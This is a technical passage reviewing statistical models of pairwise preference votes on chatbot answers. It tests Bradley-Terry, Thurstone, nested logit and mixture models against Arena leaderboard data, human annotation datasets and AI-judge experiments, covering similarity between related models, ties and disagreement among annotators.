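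This freedom has drawbacks. After the first round, the fitting problem may have several local optima, and the method can't guarantee finding the best one. The learned curve may also give an upset a probability of exactly zero, and if that upset occurs in the held-out data, the log loss is infinite. Yamasaki's tests on real data cover English football, American baseball and men's tennis, so they don't show how well the method fits human judgments of AI outputs.

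A less flexible option is a family of curves that Yamasaki credits to Hal Stern. Bradley-Terry describes a match between randomly scoring teams in which the first goal wins, and Stern's curves describe one in which the first team to reach s goals wins. As s grows, the curve approaches the normal one, apart from its scale. In the example where A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time, s = 2 predicts that A beats C 88.6% of the time, halfway between Bradley-Terry and Case V. Estimating s from votes would replace the choice of a noise distribution, but the estimate would probably have a wide margin of error because the curves differ so little.

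### Stated strength of preference

Some datasets record how strongly a person preferred one answer to another, which gives another way to study the curve. If the stated strength reflects the quality gap, people should agree more often about pairs with stronger preferences, and how quickly agreement rises with strength should show the curve's shape.

The rates at which people repeated their judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that they follow their usual preference about 71% of the time when it is slight and 85% when it is strong. The quality gap behind a strong preference is then about 1.9 times the gap behind a slight one on both the logistic and normal scales, so both curves can describe the data equally well. With only 29 slight and 46 strong preferences, even the difference between the two rates could be chance.

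A much larger check uses HelpSteer3, a dataset from Nvidia in which several people rated each pair of answers from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better) in favour of one side. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set aside one person's judgment at a time and kept only the cases where all the others favoured the same answer. They then checked whether the remaining person agreed:

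| Average strength among the others | Judgments set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement rises with preference strength, but it is hard to believe that ordinary readers would make 3,929 judgments without a single dissent. One reason for the result is that the check excludes pairs on which the other annotators disagreed. Another may be data cleaning. If a dataset leaves out pairs with widely scattered ratings, it can never include a case where two people give a rating of 3 for one answer and a third votes for the other, however often this happens. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series, reports removing pairs whose true preference was too uncertain. Chance-corrected agreement reached 0.878 once pairs with no overall preference were also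 removed. If HelpSteer3 was cleaned similarly, that alone could produce much of the rise in the table.

Khorasani and colleagues caution that their check does not show that the labels are evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. If "much better" can mean a gap either two or four times as large as "slightly better", almost any rising curve will fit. People may also use the words differently, so *ResponseRank* compares stated strengths only within each annotator's judgments.

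A better method would treat the judge's impression of the difference between two answers as the true gap plus noise, and each label as a range of that impression. Khorasani and colleagues describe such a model but do not use it for training. It extends the idea of a tie threshold to more thresholds. Because every pair shares the same thresholds, fitting the model once with normal noise and once with logistic noise would compare the curves without assuming equal steps between labels. This would need unfiltered data with several judges per pair.

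Zhang and colleagues found that reward model scores, which could otherwise be used to measure the quality gap, are a poor guide to human agreement. Reward models predicted similar gaps for pairs that divided people and pairs on which people agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Under Bradley-Terry, an evenly divided pair should have a gap near zero. The logistic curve may not be the problem, because a network that has learned the wrong gaps would give badly calibrated win rates with any curve. Plotting human agreement against reward gaps would therefore mostly test the network.

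### Scores or ranks

The evidence against the reverse-major-index model is much clearer. Under this model, the better-ranked chatbot always has the same odds of winning, so two chatbots would have the same win rate against any opponent ranked above both or below both. Their results against those opponents would then predict an even split when the two meet. In the Arena log, however, results against shared opponents predict head-to-head results almost one for one. The model may still be useful for training a chatbot, but it does not describe how people vote on a leaderboard.

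The Kendall version is harder to reject than the three-chatbot example suggests, because its prediction of 84.4% applies only when A, B and C are neighbours in the central ranking. In a long ranking with φ = 0.95, an item beats one 29 places below it 73.4% of the time and one 58 places below it 88.7% of the time. Bradley-Terry would predict 88.4% for the second figure. Over long distances, the Kendall model behaves much like a model with scores that must be evenly spaced.

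A test of the Kendall model on leaderboards should check for this even spacing. The top of Arena's table in November 2026 does not look evenly spaced, since the gap between first and second place was wider than the gap between seventh and tenth, though gaps this small could partly be sampling error. Makur and Singh, Tang and colleagues, and Bakshi and colleagues did not fit a Mallows model to their votes. Makur and Singh mention Mallows as an alternative when their test rejects a model with scores. It is unlikely to help on Arena, because Bradley-Terry can already describe evenly spaced chatbots closely and can also describe unevenly spaced ones.

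When a prompt has only two answers, they are always neighbours in the ranking, so a Mallows model with one φ for all prompts predicts the same level of agreement on every pair. If each prompt has its own φ, as in *MallowsPO*, the model can match any win rate. Bradley-Terry can do the same with a suitable score gap for each prompt, so in this case votes on two answers cannot show whether people respond to scores or only to ranks.

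## When the answers compared resemble each other

Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Thurstone's Case V all assume that the noise in each item's score is independent of the noise in the others. This assumption is least plausible when two items are similar, such as two versions of the same chatbot.

### Debreu's example

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener choosing between recordings of Debussy's string quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, then added a second recording of the symphony under another conductor. Suppose the listener picks Debussy half the time against either Beethoven recording and has no preference between the two conductors. Luce's formula then gives all three recordings equal weight, so Debussy's share should fall from a half to a third when all three are on offer. But a listener who is choosing between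 Debussy and Beethoven would still pick Debussy about half the time and split the rest evenly between the two conductors. The odds of Debussy against the first Beethoven recording would rise from even to 2 to 1, which IIA rules out.

Later writers replaced the recordings with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Under Luce's axiom, a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half would drive only a third of the time once the bus company painted half its buses blue.

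Thurstone's Case V gives the same wrong answer, because three items with equal scores and independent noise each win a third of the time. Independent noise gives the second Beethoven recording a separate chance of beating Debussy. But a listener in the mood for Debussy prefers it to both Beethoven recordings, so the two recordings share nearly all their noise.

### Similar items in pairs

Similarity also affects choices between two items, the only kind Arena records. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells Leonard Savage's story of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child prefers it to the plain bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. This could not happen if win rates depended only on the difference between two scores, because the plain bicycle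 and the pony would have equal scores and the bell would give the new bicycle the same lead over both. The bell decides the choice between the bicycles because it is their only difference, but it has little effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony, which differ in almost everything.

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates were right 85% of the time when the smaller rectangle was similar in shape to the larger one, and 67% of the time when it was less similar. The log-odds of a correct answer were about 2.4 times as high for the similar shapes, although the difference in area was the same.

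A model can allow for this by dividing the score gap by a measure of how different the two items are:

P(A beats B) = F( (u_A − u_B) / d_AB ).

F is a fixed rising curve, and d behaves like a distance, so going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. He and Natenzon proved that models of this kind can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the rates satisfy moderate transitivity. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C more than 60% of the time. If only the score difference matters, A must beat C more than 80% of the time, whatever the shape of the curve. The inmates' judgments break this stricter rule. The largest rectangle beat the similar one 85% of the time, and the two smaller ones beat each other equally often, so the largest should have beaten the third at least 85% of the time.

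### Related chatbots on Arena

AI labs release chatbots in families, which makes Arena a good place to look for this effect. Bakshi and colleagues labelled every pair in the log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models before they used any votes. A pair could be two versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023), two sizes of one generation (Llama 3 70B and 8B), two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted the equation

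log-odds that A beats B = k · (s_A − s_B),

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated separately for each kind of relation. The multiplier k measures decisiveness, which is how steeply a pair's odds of winning rise with the difference in scores. When k is 1.37, a win rate that Bradley-Terry would put at 55% becomes 57%, and one it would put at 70% becomes 76%.

The main analysis drops ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes. That leaves 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, including 17 pairs of versions, 49 pairs of sizes and 119 other pairs from the same lab. The multipliers were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for the same lab, so votes were more one-sided between more closely related models. A likelihood-ratio test strongly rejects plain Bradley-Terry, even after allowing for the extra variation in Arena's win rates.

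Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its direct votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3% (0.61 versus 0.42 in log-odds). The sampling error in the direct win rate is only about half a percentage point, so chance in those votes can't explain the gap. The gap is larger for two models from the Chinese lab 01.AI. Plain scores give yi-large-preview a 55% chance against yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes.

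The same pattern appears without fitting any multipliers. When Bakshi and colleagues compared direct with indirect results, the slope was close to 1 for unrelated pairs but 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for the same lab. Related models tend to have smaller score gaps, so they also compared related pairs with unrelated pairs that had similar gaps. The slopes for related pairs were still higher, by 0.28 for versions, 0.24 for sizes and 0.11 for the same lab, and the 95% intervals for all three differences were above zero.

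An Arena release from April to July 2025, with 53 newer models, gives similar but weaker evidence. It has about a thirteenth as many votes as the 2024 release, and the interval for each relation either barely excludes 1 or includes it. When the minimum is lowered to 30 votes per pair, the three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but they no longer rise steadily with relatedness. The table compares the two releases and several variations of the 2024 analysis, with 95% intervals for the main estimates.

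| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ties dropped | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Both releases pooled | 1.35 (1.12–1.62) | 1.25 (1.17–1.34) | 1.12 (1.07–1.17) |
| 2024, all ties kept as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024, ties as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
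| 2024, new scores every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024, first four weeks after launch dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2024, same mix of prompts for all pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Timing probably doesn't explain the effect. It could have mattered because Arena shows new models often after launch, frequently against their predecessors. If voters or models changed over time, votes from those weeks might not match a model's long-run score. But the effect remains when each model gets a new score every week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

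Differences between prompts are harder to rule out. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds on every prompt, and a new version is always ahead of the old one by 0.5 in log-odds. A rival from another lab leads the old version by 2 on half of the prompts and trails it by 2 on the rest. The new version beats the old one in 62% of votes. Averaged over prompts, the rival ties with the old version and loses to the new one in 55% of votes, so comparisons through the rival imply that the new version beats the old one only 55% of the time. Votes between the two versions look unusually decisive because both are good at the same prompts, even though people judged this pair the same way as the others. Differences in taste between groups of people could have the same effect.

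Bakshi and colleagues tested the explanation by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for every topic. In the 2025 release, the multipliers rose from 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24, when they should have fallen if differences between those topics caused the effect. But the topics are broad enough that a single one can contain prompts that suit different models. The researchers could not separate differences between voters from similarity within a single vote.

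### More ties and clearer wins

Voters also declare more ties between related models. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Related models are often close in quality, which explains part of the difference, but most of it remains when the pairs compared have similar score gaps.

Counting ties as half-wins weakens the effect because related models tie more often, which pulls their win rates towards one half and hides some of the decisiveness of the other votes. If one model wins 65% of the decisive votes, its overall win rate is 60% with 35% ties but 58% with 44% ties. Davidson's model avoids this by giving ties a separate parameter. Its version multiplier is 1.21 when it includes votes for "both are bad" and 1.43 when it includes only plain ties. The multipliers for sizes and for the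 same lab barely change.

A correlated Thurstone model with a tie threshold predicts both patterns. A rough calculation for evenly matched models gives about the right numbers. If the threshold produces 35% ties between unrelated models, adding enough shared noise to produce multipliers of 1.37 and 1.26 on decisive votes raises ties to 44% and 41%, respectively. Bakshi and colleagues did not fit this model. Fitting it would be a useful test because the same correlation would have to account for both the ties and the decisive votes.

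### Correlated noise and nested logit

Thurstone's full law turns the multipliers into correlations. Suppose all impressions have the same variance, with a correlation of ρ between related models and ρ₀ between unrelated ones. Then

k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) ).

If unrelated models share no noise, multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. Most labs train on overlapping data, so unrelated models probably share some noise too. If the correlation between their noise is ρ₀ = 0.3, the three correlations become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. These figures are approximate because the multipliers come from a logistic curve and Thurstone's law uses a normal one.

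The finding counts against Case V as much as against Bradley-Terry. Switching from Bradley-Terry's logistic curve to Case V's normal curve changes predicted win rates by less than one percentage point, while the prediction for the two Llama models is wrong by more than four points. No other curve would solve the problem either, because the same score gap corresponds to different win rates for related and unrelated models.

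Nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s, makes a similar correction to Plackett-Luce. It puts similar items in groups called nests, and items in the same nest share part of their noise. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means no shared noise. The probability of choosing item i from nest N is

P(i) = [ W_N^λ / Σ W_M^λ ] · [ e^(s_i/λ) / W_N ], where W_N is the sum of e^(s_j/λ) over the items j in N.

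The first bracket is the chance of choosing the nest, where the sum runs over all nests M and each nest has its own λ. The second is the chance of choosing the item within that nest. If both answers on the screen come from the same nest, the first bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to σ((s_i − s_j)/λ). This is the equation with a multiplier, where k = 1/λ, so the Arena estimates correspond to λ = 0.73 for versions, 0.79 for sizes and 0.89 for the same lab. When nests contain smaller nests, the nested logit requires λ to be no larger in a smaller nest than in the one containing it, and the 2024 estimates satisfy this.

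Correlated Thurstone models and nested logit both divide the score gap between two items by a distance, as He and Natenzon show. The distance is the standard deviation of the difference in noise for the Thurstone model and λ for nested logit. The models also give similar predictions when there is a third item. If two of three equally good answers come from versions of one chatbot, nested logit with λ = 0.73 predicts that the unrelated answer will be ranked first 37.6% of the time, and a Thurstone model with a correlation of 0.47 predicts 38.1%. Luce's axiom implies 33.3%. If the two related answers were exact copies, the figure would be 50%, as in Debreu's example.

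Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that votes on pairs alone aren't enough to identify a full set of correlations. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only three multipliers and assigning one to each pair of chatbots by family, so their method can't detect when two unrelated chatbots write alike.

### Wording as a predictor

To test whether the answers themselves explain the effect, Bakshi and colleagues replaced the family labels with measures of how similar two models' answers are. They compared wording by vocabulary overlap, giving rare words more weight, and style by features such as headings, lists and length. They compared meaning with a neural network that places texts with similar content close together.

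Similarity of wording was the best single predictor of decisiveness in the 2025 release. Each standard deviation of similarity multiplied decisiveness by 1.12, and once wording was accounted for, the family labels added almost no predictive power. Answers from two versions of the same model are 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair, which alone would give them a multiplier between 1.3 and 1.4. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor, with a multiplier of 1.07 per standard deviation. Large differences in length made votes less decisive.

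The results were weaker in an Arena release from mid-2024. The multiplier for wording was 1.08, style predicted slightly better than wording, and the family labels still added information. Subsampling the 2025 votes did not reproduce this difference, so sample size does not explain it. In both releases, similar wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning. This would make sense if readers react to a format they like or dislike and the reaction cancels when both answers use it. The evidence is only correlational, since models from one family share much more than their wording.

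### Limited attention

Readers might also find near-copies harder to tell apart. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a reader who has limited time and may miss what matters. The log-odds of preferring one answer are

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find. The multiplier β measures how much of this difference gets through to the vote, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the answer on the left. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few readers notice. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

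If β varies between pairs, Bradley-Terry can even get the order wrong. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers and C the worst, but readers notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference between A and either of them. Suppose A beats B and C in 52.5% of votes each, and B beats C in 62.2%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C, which puts B first even though A beats both B and C.

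Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention predicts the opposite of what they found. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, β should be low and votes close to even, but votes between related models are more decisive than average. The extra ties don't explain the mismatch, because the multipliers stay above 1 when ties count as half-wins. But Xing makes no specific prediction about related chatbots, and the equation would fit if β were higher for them. The remaining difference between two nearly identical texts might be easier to spot, as with the two bicycles. In that case, the attention model describes the Arena result but does not predict it.

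The attention model is also very hard to test with votes alone. Xing proved that any set of quality scores can reproduce any win rates strictly between 0 and 1 if β and η are free to vary between pairs. Instead of estimating β, Xing used 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots to test whether one score per chatbot is enough. The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that score differences can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from Bradley-Terry (p = 0.008).

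This result agrees with the one on related models, since a multiplier above 1 for some pairs also produces a cyclic part. Xing acknowledges that the result does not show whether attention, similarity or a mixture of prompts is the cause. The misfit is also small, at 0.0013 bits per vote (about 0.0009 in log loss) after allowing for sampling noise.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In one experiment, 25 people judging the angles of bars took 2.2 seconds on average when two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times could help identify answers that are truly close, but they would probably not reveal an error that readers never notice.

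### What a correction gains

Bakshi and colleagues built a correction that adds a decisiveness multiplier and a tie multiplier for each of the three relations, six parameters in all. On a held-out random fifth of the 2024 votes, it reduced the log loss by about 0.001 from roughly 1.05. The tie multipliers alone produced nearly all of this improvement. Much more flexible models gained at most 0.0002, including the covariance model of Ameli and colleagues and a model based on Xing's that gives each pair its own scale. Those models did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs that were not in the data used to fit them.

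The decisiveness multipliers improve the predicted odds between related models. They reduced the calibration slope on held-out decisive votes from 1.09 to 1.04, where 1 is perfect, which removed about half of the error. Log loss barely improves because it is insensitive to small errors in probabilities near 50%. If two models differ by 0.5 in log-odds, a 10% error in the slope raises log loss by only about 0.0003 per vote.

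Whether the correction works on new chatbots is less clear. In one test, the researchers estimated the multipliers from the 2024 log and applied them unchanged to related models in the 2025 release. The log loss on decisive votes improved by 0.0001, with an interval from −0.0029 to +0.0017. Plain scores had put the odds too close to even, but the multipliers moved them too far away. A single multiplier for all related pairs in the newer data would have been about 1.11, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.28 when the researchers resampled whole labs. A lab that multiplied the log-odds between its two latest versions by 1.37 would probably exaggerate the difference.

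The leaderboard barely changes, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. No model in the 2024 log moved by more than eight points or three places, and no two related models changed order.

Direct votes work better for a lab comparing a new version with the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this choice with their fitted multipliers. With 1,000 direct votes, the estimated win rate had a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 votes against unrelated models and plain Bradley-Terry scores, the error was 3.0 points, and more votes could not reduce it below about 2.5. The simulation assumes the multipliers are correct, so if they are smaller for new models, direct votes have less of an advantage.

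### Adding a third answer

Debreu's original prediction concerns three options. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with AI judges so that they could control exactly which answers each judge saw. Eight chatbots answered 200 prompts from Arena, and four AI judges (GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) made 138,400 choices from sets of two or three answers.

Each test compared two sets of three chatbots. One set contained a chatbot, its sibling and an outsider from another lab. The other replaced the sibling with an unrelated chatbot of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the outsider against the first chatbot should be the same in both sets. If the sibling takes votes mainly from the first chatbot, those odds should be higher when the sibling is present. For equally good answers, the λ values from Arena predict a rise in log-odds of 0.19 for versions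 and 0.14 for sizes.

The rise averaged 0.10 over the four judges, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. But this figure pools choices from all 200 prompts, and siblings tended to do well or badly on the same prompts. Comparing choices on the same prompt reduced the rise to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, so at least part of the pooled effect seems to come from mixing prompts. Within prompts, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed clear increases of 0.12, while the other two judges showed none. Nested logit did not fit the judges consistently either, since for three of the four, the λ values estimated from pairs predicted choices among three answers worse than Luce's axiom did.

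Some evidence on people comes from PRISM, whose participants rated up to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice. Ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50. The average correlation was 0.27 between sizes of a model, 0.33 between other models from the same lab, and 0.14 between unrelated models. But GPT-3.5's ratings had correlations of about 0.4 with those of several unrelated models, so a common style may matter as much as family.

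The effect on people's choices was less clear. When another version of the same model was also on the screen, an outsider's log-odds against the first model rose by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). Different sizes of the same model and other models from the same lab showed no sign of a rise. PRISM has only two pairs of versions, and one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear increase of 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). The correlations in the ratings predict a rise of about 0.20 for versions, so the choices are consistent with shared noise but too few to confirm it.

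### Two answers from the same chatbot

Two answers tend to be most alike when the same chatbot gives both to the same prompt. Reward models and DPO policies are often trained on a mix of these pairs and pairs from different chatbots. If votes on same-chatbot pairs are more decisive, using a single β in DPO would misstate the difference in reward between the two answers. Arena scores can't be used to test whether they are, because the scores average over prompts.

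MultiPref's designers paired six chatbots in every combination, about 500 times each, so the site's choice of matchups can't distort the result. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.47 (interval 0.83 to 2.37) for two sizes of one model, based on a single pair of chatbots, and 1.11 (interval 0.93 to 1.31) for models from the same lab. The same-lab multiplier was 1.36 for crowdworkers and 0.88 for experts. As with Arena, this analysis gives each chatbot one score over all prompts.

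The most direct test uses 177,467 human comparisons of text summaries, which OpenAI researchers released in 2020. Many compare two summaries of the same post by the same AI model. Bakshi and colleagues gave each summary its own quality, so that very uneven output from a model would not make its comparisons look more decisive than they were. The multiplier for two summaries by one model was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. But separate fits gave 1.02 for the training data and 1.08 for the validation data, and both intervals included 1. Comparisons between AI summaries also became less decisive as the summaries became more similar in meaning, which is the opposite of the pattern on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues regard the test as inconclusive.

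## When people or prompts disagree

Pooled votes can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when every judge follows it exactly. Suppose half the judges read carefully and have log-odds of 3 for A over B and 3 for B over C, and therefore 6 for A over C. The other half choose at random.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Random half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
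| All votes pooled | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, from the first two pooled rates | – | – | 87.6% |

None of these judges is rank-based, but an analyst who saw only their pooled votes might conclude that people respond to rank order and ignore the size of the quality gap. The reverse-major-index model predicts 72.6% for A against C, and the analyst would need about 3,000 votes on that pair to reject it.

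Differences between prompts can have the same effect. If half of all prompts show a clear difference between three chatbots and the other half show none, the pooled rates are exactly those in the table. Pooling can also raise a win rate above the Bradley-Terry prediction, as it did for A against C in the earlier example with coding prompts.

The distortion is large here because the careful judges find the matchups so one-sided. If their log-odds were 0.5 for each neighbouring pair, the pooled rates would be 56.1% for neighbours and 61.6% for A against C, close to the 62.1% that Bradley-Terry would predict for A against C. Arena favours close contests, so its voters could differ a lot in how carefully they read with little effect on the scores.

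### What anonymous votes hide

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or standards. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much of it an analyst can recover. It describes each pair of answers with three numbers: the overall lean towards either answer, the stable disagreement (how much usual preferences vary from person to person), and the share of judgments in which the person has no real preference.

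If each person votes once, anonymously, and can't declare a tie, the votes show only the share of people who chose each output. An even split could come from judges who all choose at random, from two camps with fixed and opposite tastes, or from people who see no difference but have to pick a side. Collecting more votes of this kind can't distinguish these cases.

Repeat votes can reveal the stable part. If votes count as +1 or −1, stable disagreement τ is the covariance between a person's first and second votes on the same pair. It follows that

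(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person's two votes disagree) = τ/2.

In the example above, two randomly chosen judges disagree about A and B 39.8% of the time, while two votes by the same judge disagree 29.5% of the time. The gap of 10.2 points comes from stable differences between judges and is about a quarter of all disagreement. If every judge had the same 72.6% chance of picking A, both rates would be 39.8%.

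The formula doesn't show what causes the stable difference between judges. In the example, judges differ in how careful they are, since nobody prefers B. Suppose instead that 85.4% of judges prefer A, 14.6% prefer B, and everyone votes for their own preference 82% of the time. A still wins 72.6% of the votes, and a judge's two votes still disagree 29.5% of the time. Analysts would need at least a third vote from each person to tell careless voters from those who prefer B.

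*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the average strength of people's preferences also can't be determined from anonymous votes. The judges in the example have average log-odds of 1.5 for A over B, but their pooled votes give 0.98. A population in which everyone had log-odds of 0.98 would produce the same votes.

### How much disagreement is stable

Measuring the stable share of disagreement requires knowing, for the same pairs, both how often people disagree with each other and how often they change their own answers. MultiPref gives the first rate, and the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the second, at 32% of 75 cases.

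The 32% figure alone sets a rough upper limit on how much of the disagreement on those pairs is stable. If a fraction p of votes favour one answer, two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. At most (50 − 32)/50, or 36%, of the disagreement would therefore be stable. Sampling error in 75 cases puts this limit between about 15% and 57%, and the real uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part. Counting a switch to "about the same" as a contradiction makes the limit too low, while people who remember their first choice make it too high. Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better.

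*Diverging Preferences* traced most disagreements in MultiPref to identifiable causes such as length, which seems to suggest that a larger share of disagreement is stable. But people who have a reason for a choice may still choose differently another time, as when a reader wants a short answer one day and a detailed one the next.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Yet tuning a chatbot to a person's own past ratings, rather than to everyone's pooled ratings, helped little. Participants picked the personal chatbot's opening answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled chatbot's in 28.5%. After full conversations, the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first, and the personal chatbot was rated only 1.5 points higher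 out of 100. Either people's tastes are mostly shared, or the 46 or so ratings per person in the original data were too few to learn individual tastes.

Prolific looked for demographic differences in HUMAINE using a statistical model that starts with Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry and adjusts each AI model's score for the voter's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The adjustments shrink towards zero unless the votes support them, which keeps chance results in small groups from looking like real differences. Across 21,352 sets of judgments, age divided people most, ethnicity moderately and politics least. None of these differences substantially changed the top of the ranking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in 97% of simulations. This is good evidence that a single consensus works for these groups, but weak evidence about how much tastes differ between people of the same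 age and background.

### When ratings contradict rankings

The same answers can also get different verdicts when the form of the question changes. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. For 500 pairs, they compared the choice with the order that the ratings implied:

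| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs. If their verdicts were unrelated but each format kept its overall split of verdicts, they would match on 33%. Most of the conflicts were pairs with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. This is partly a result of the coarse rating scale, since about 80% of ratings were above 4. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

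The two verdicts conflict less when the same person gives both on a finer scale. In PRISM-X, which did this, about 78% of pairs came out in the same order. Some of the conflict in the 2023 data therefore probably comes from differences between annotators and from the coarse scale, but people's explanations suggested that the format also changed which qualities they valued.

Whether people rate answers or choose between them can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. People then judged the selected answers against another chatbot's. When people chose between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers,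 the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A ranking model fitted to one feedback format may therefore reflect the format as well as people's preferences.

### Mixtures and other remedies

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of several groups, each with its own scores. For two groups with scores a and b, where the first group casts a share w of the votes,

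P(A beats B) = w · σ(a_A − a_B) + (1 − w) · σ(b_A − b_B).

The example of careful and random judges is a mixture of this kind, with w = 0.5 and equal scores for all items in the second group.

Analysts can sometimes recover both groups from anonymous votes on pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that exact win rates among five or more items determine a two-group Bradley-Terry mixture, apart from rare special cases. Fewer items are not enough because four items give only six win rates for seven unknown numbers, while five give ten for nine. Arena has plenty of chatbots, but its win rates contain sampling error, and close contests look almost the same whether the voters form one group or two.

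Longer rankings contain more information because each one comes from a single person. Zhang and colleagues proved that rankings of four items are enough to identify two Plackett-Luce groups, again with rare exceptions. Rankings of three are too short because, according to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), different mixtures of k groups can produce identical rankings when there are 2k − 1 items or fewer. The four-way rankings in PRISM-X are therefore just long enough to look for two groups of readers. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows how choices from subsets of four items can also provide the necessary information, so complete rankings are not essential. *MoPLEx* (2026) applies Plackett-Luce mixtures to candidate answers from AI models.

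In a Mallows mixture, each group has its own central ranking and dispersion φ. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) gave the first efficient algorithm guaranteed to recover two such groups from full rankings. Pairwise votes can also be enough if the data show which votes came from the same person. In *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama borrowed a method for finding topics in documents, treating each user as a document and each vote as a word. Votes that often come from the same people suggest a shared ranking, just as words that often appear together suggest a topic.

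User labels also allow a simpler remedy when people differ only in how carefully they judge. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) keeps one set of scores but lets accuracy vary between users, with either normal or Gumbel noise. This model would fit the example exactly, without a second set of scores for the random judges.

A separate dispersion for each prompt also fits the example if the random votes come from uninformative prompts. It doesn't help if careful and careless people answer the same prompt, or if two groups prefer opposite answers. With two opposed groups, the fitted model would show weak agreement on one order when there is strong agreement on two.

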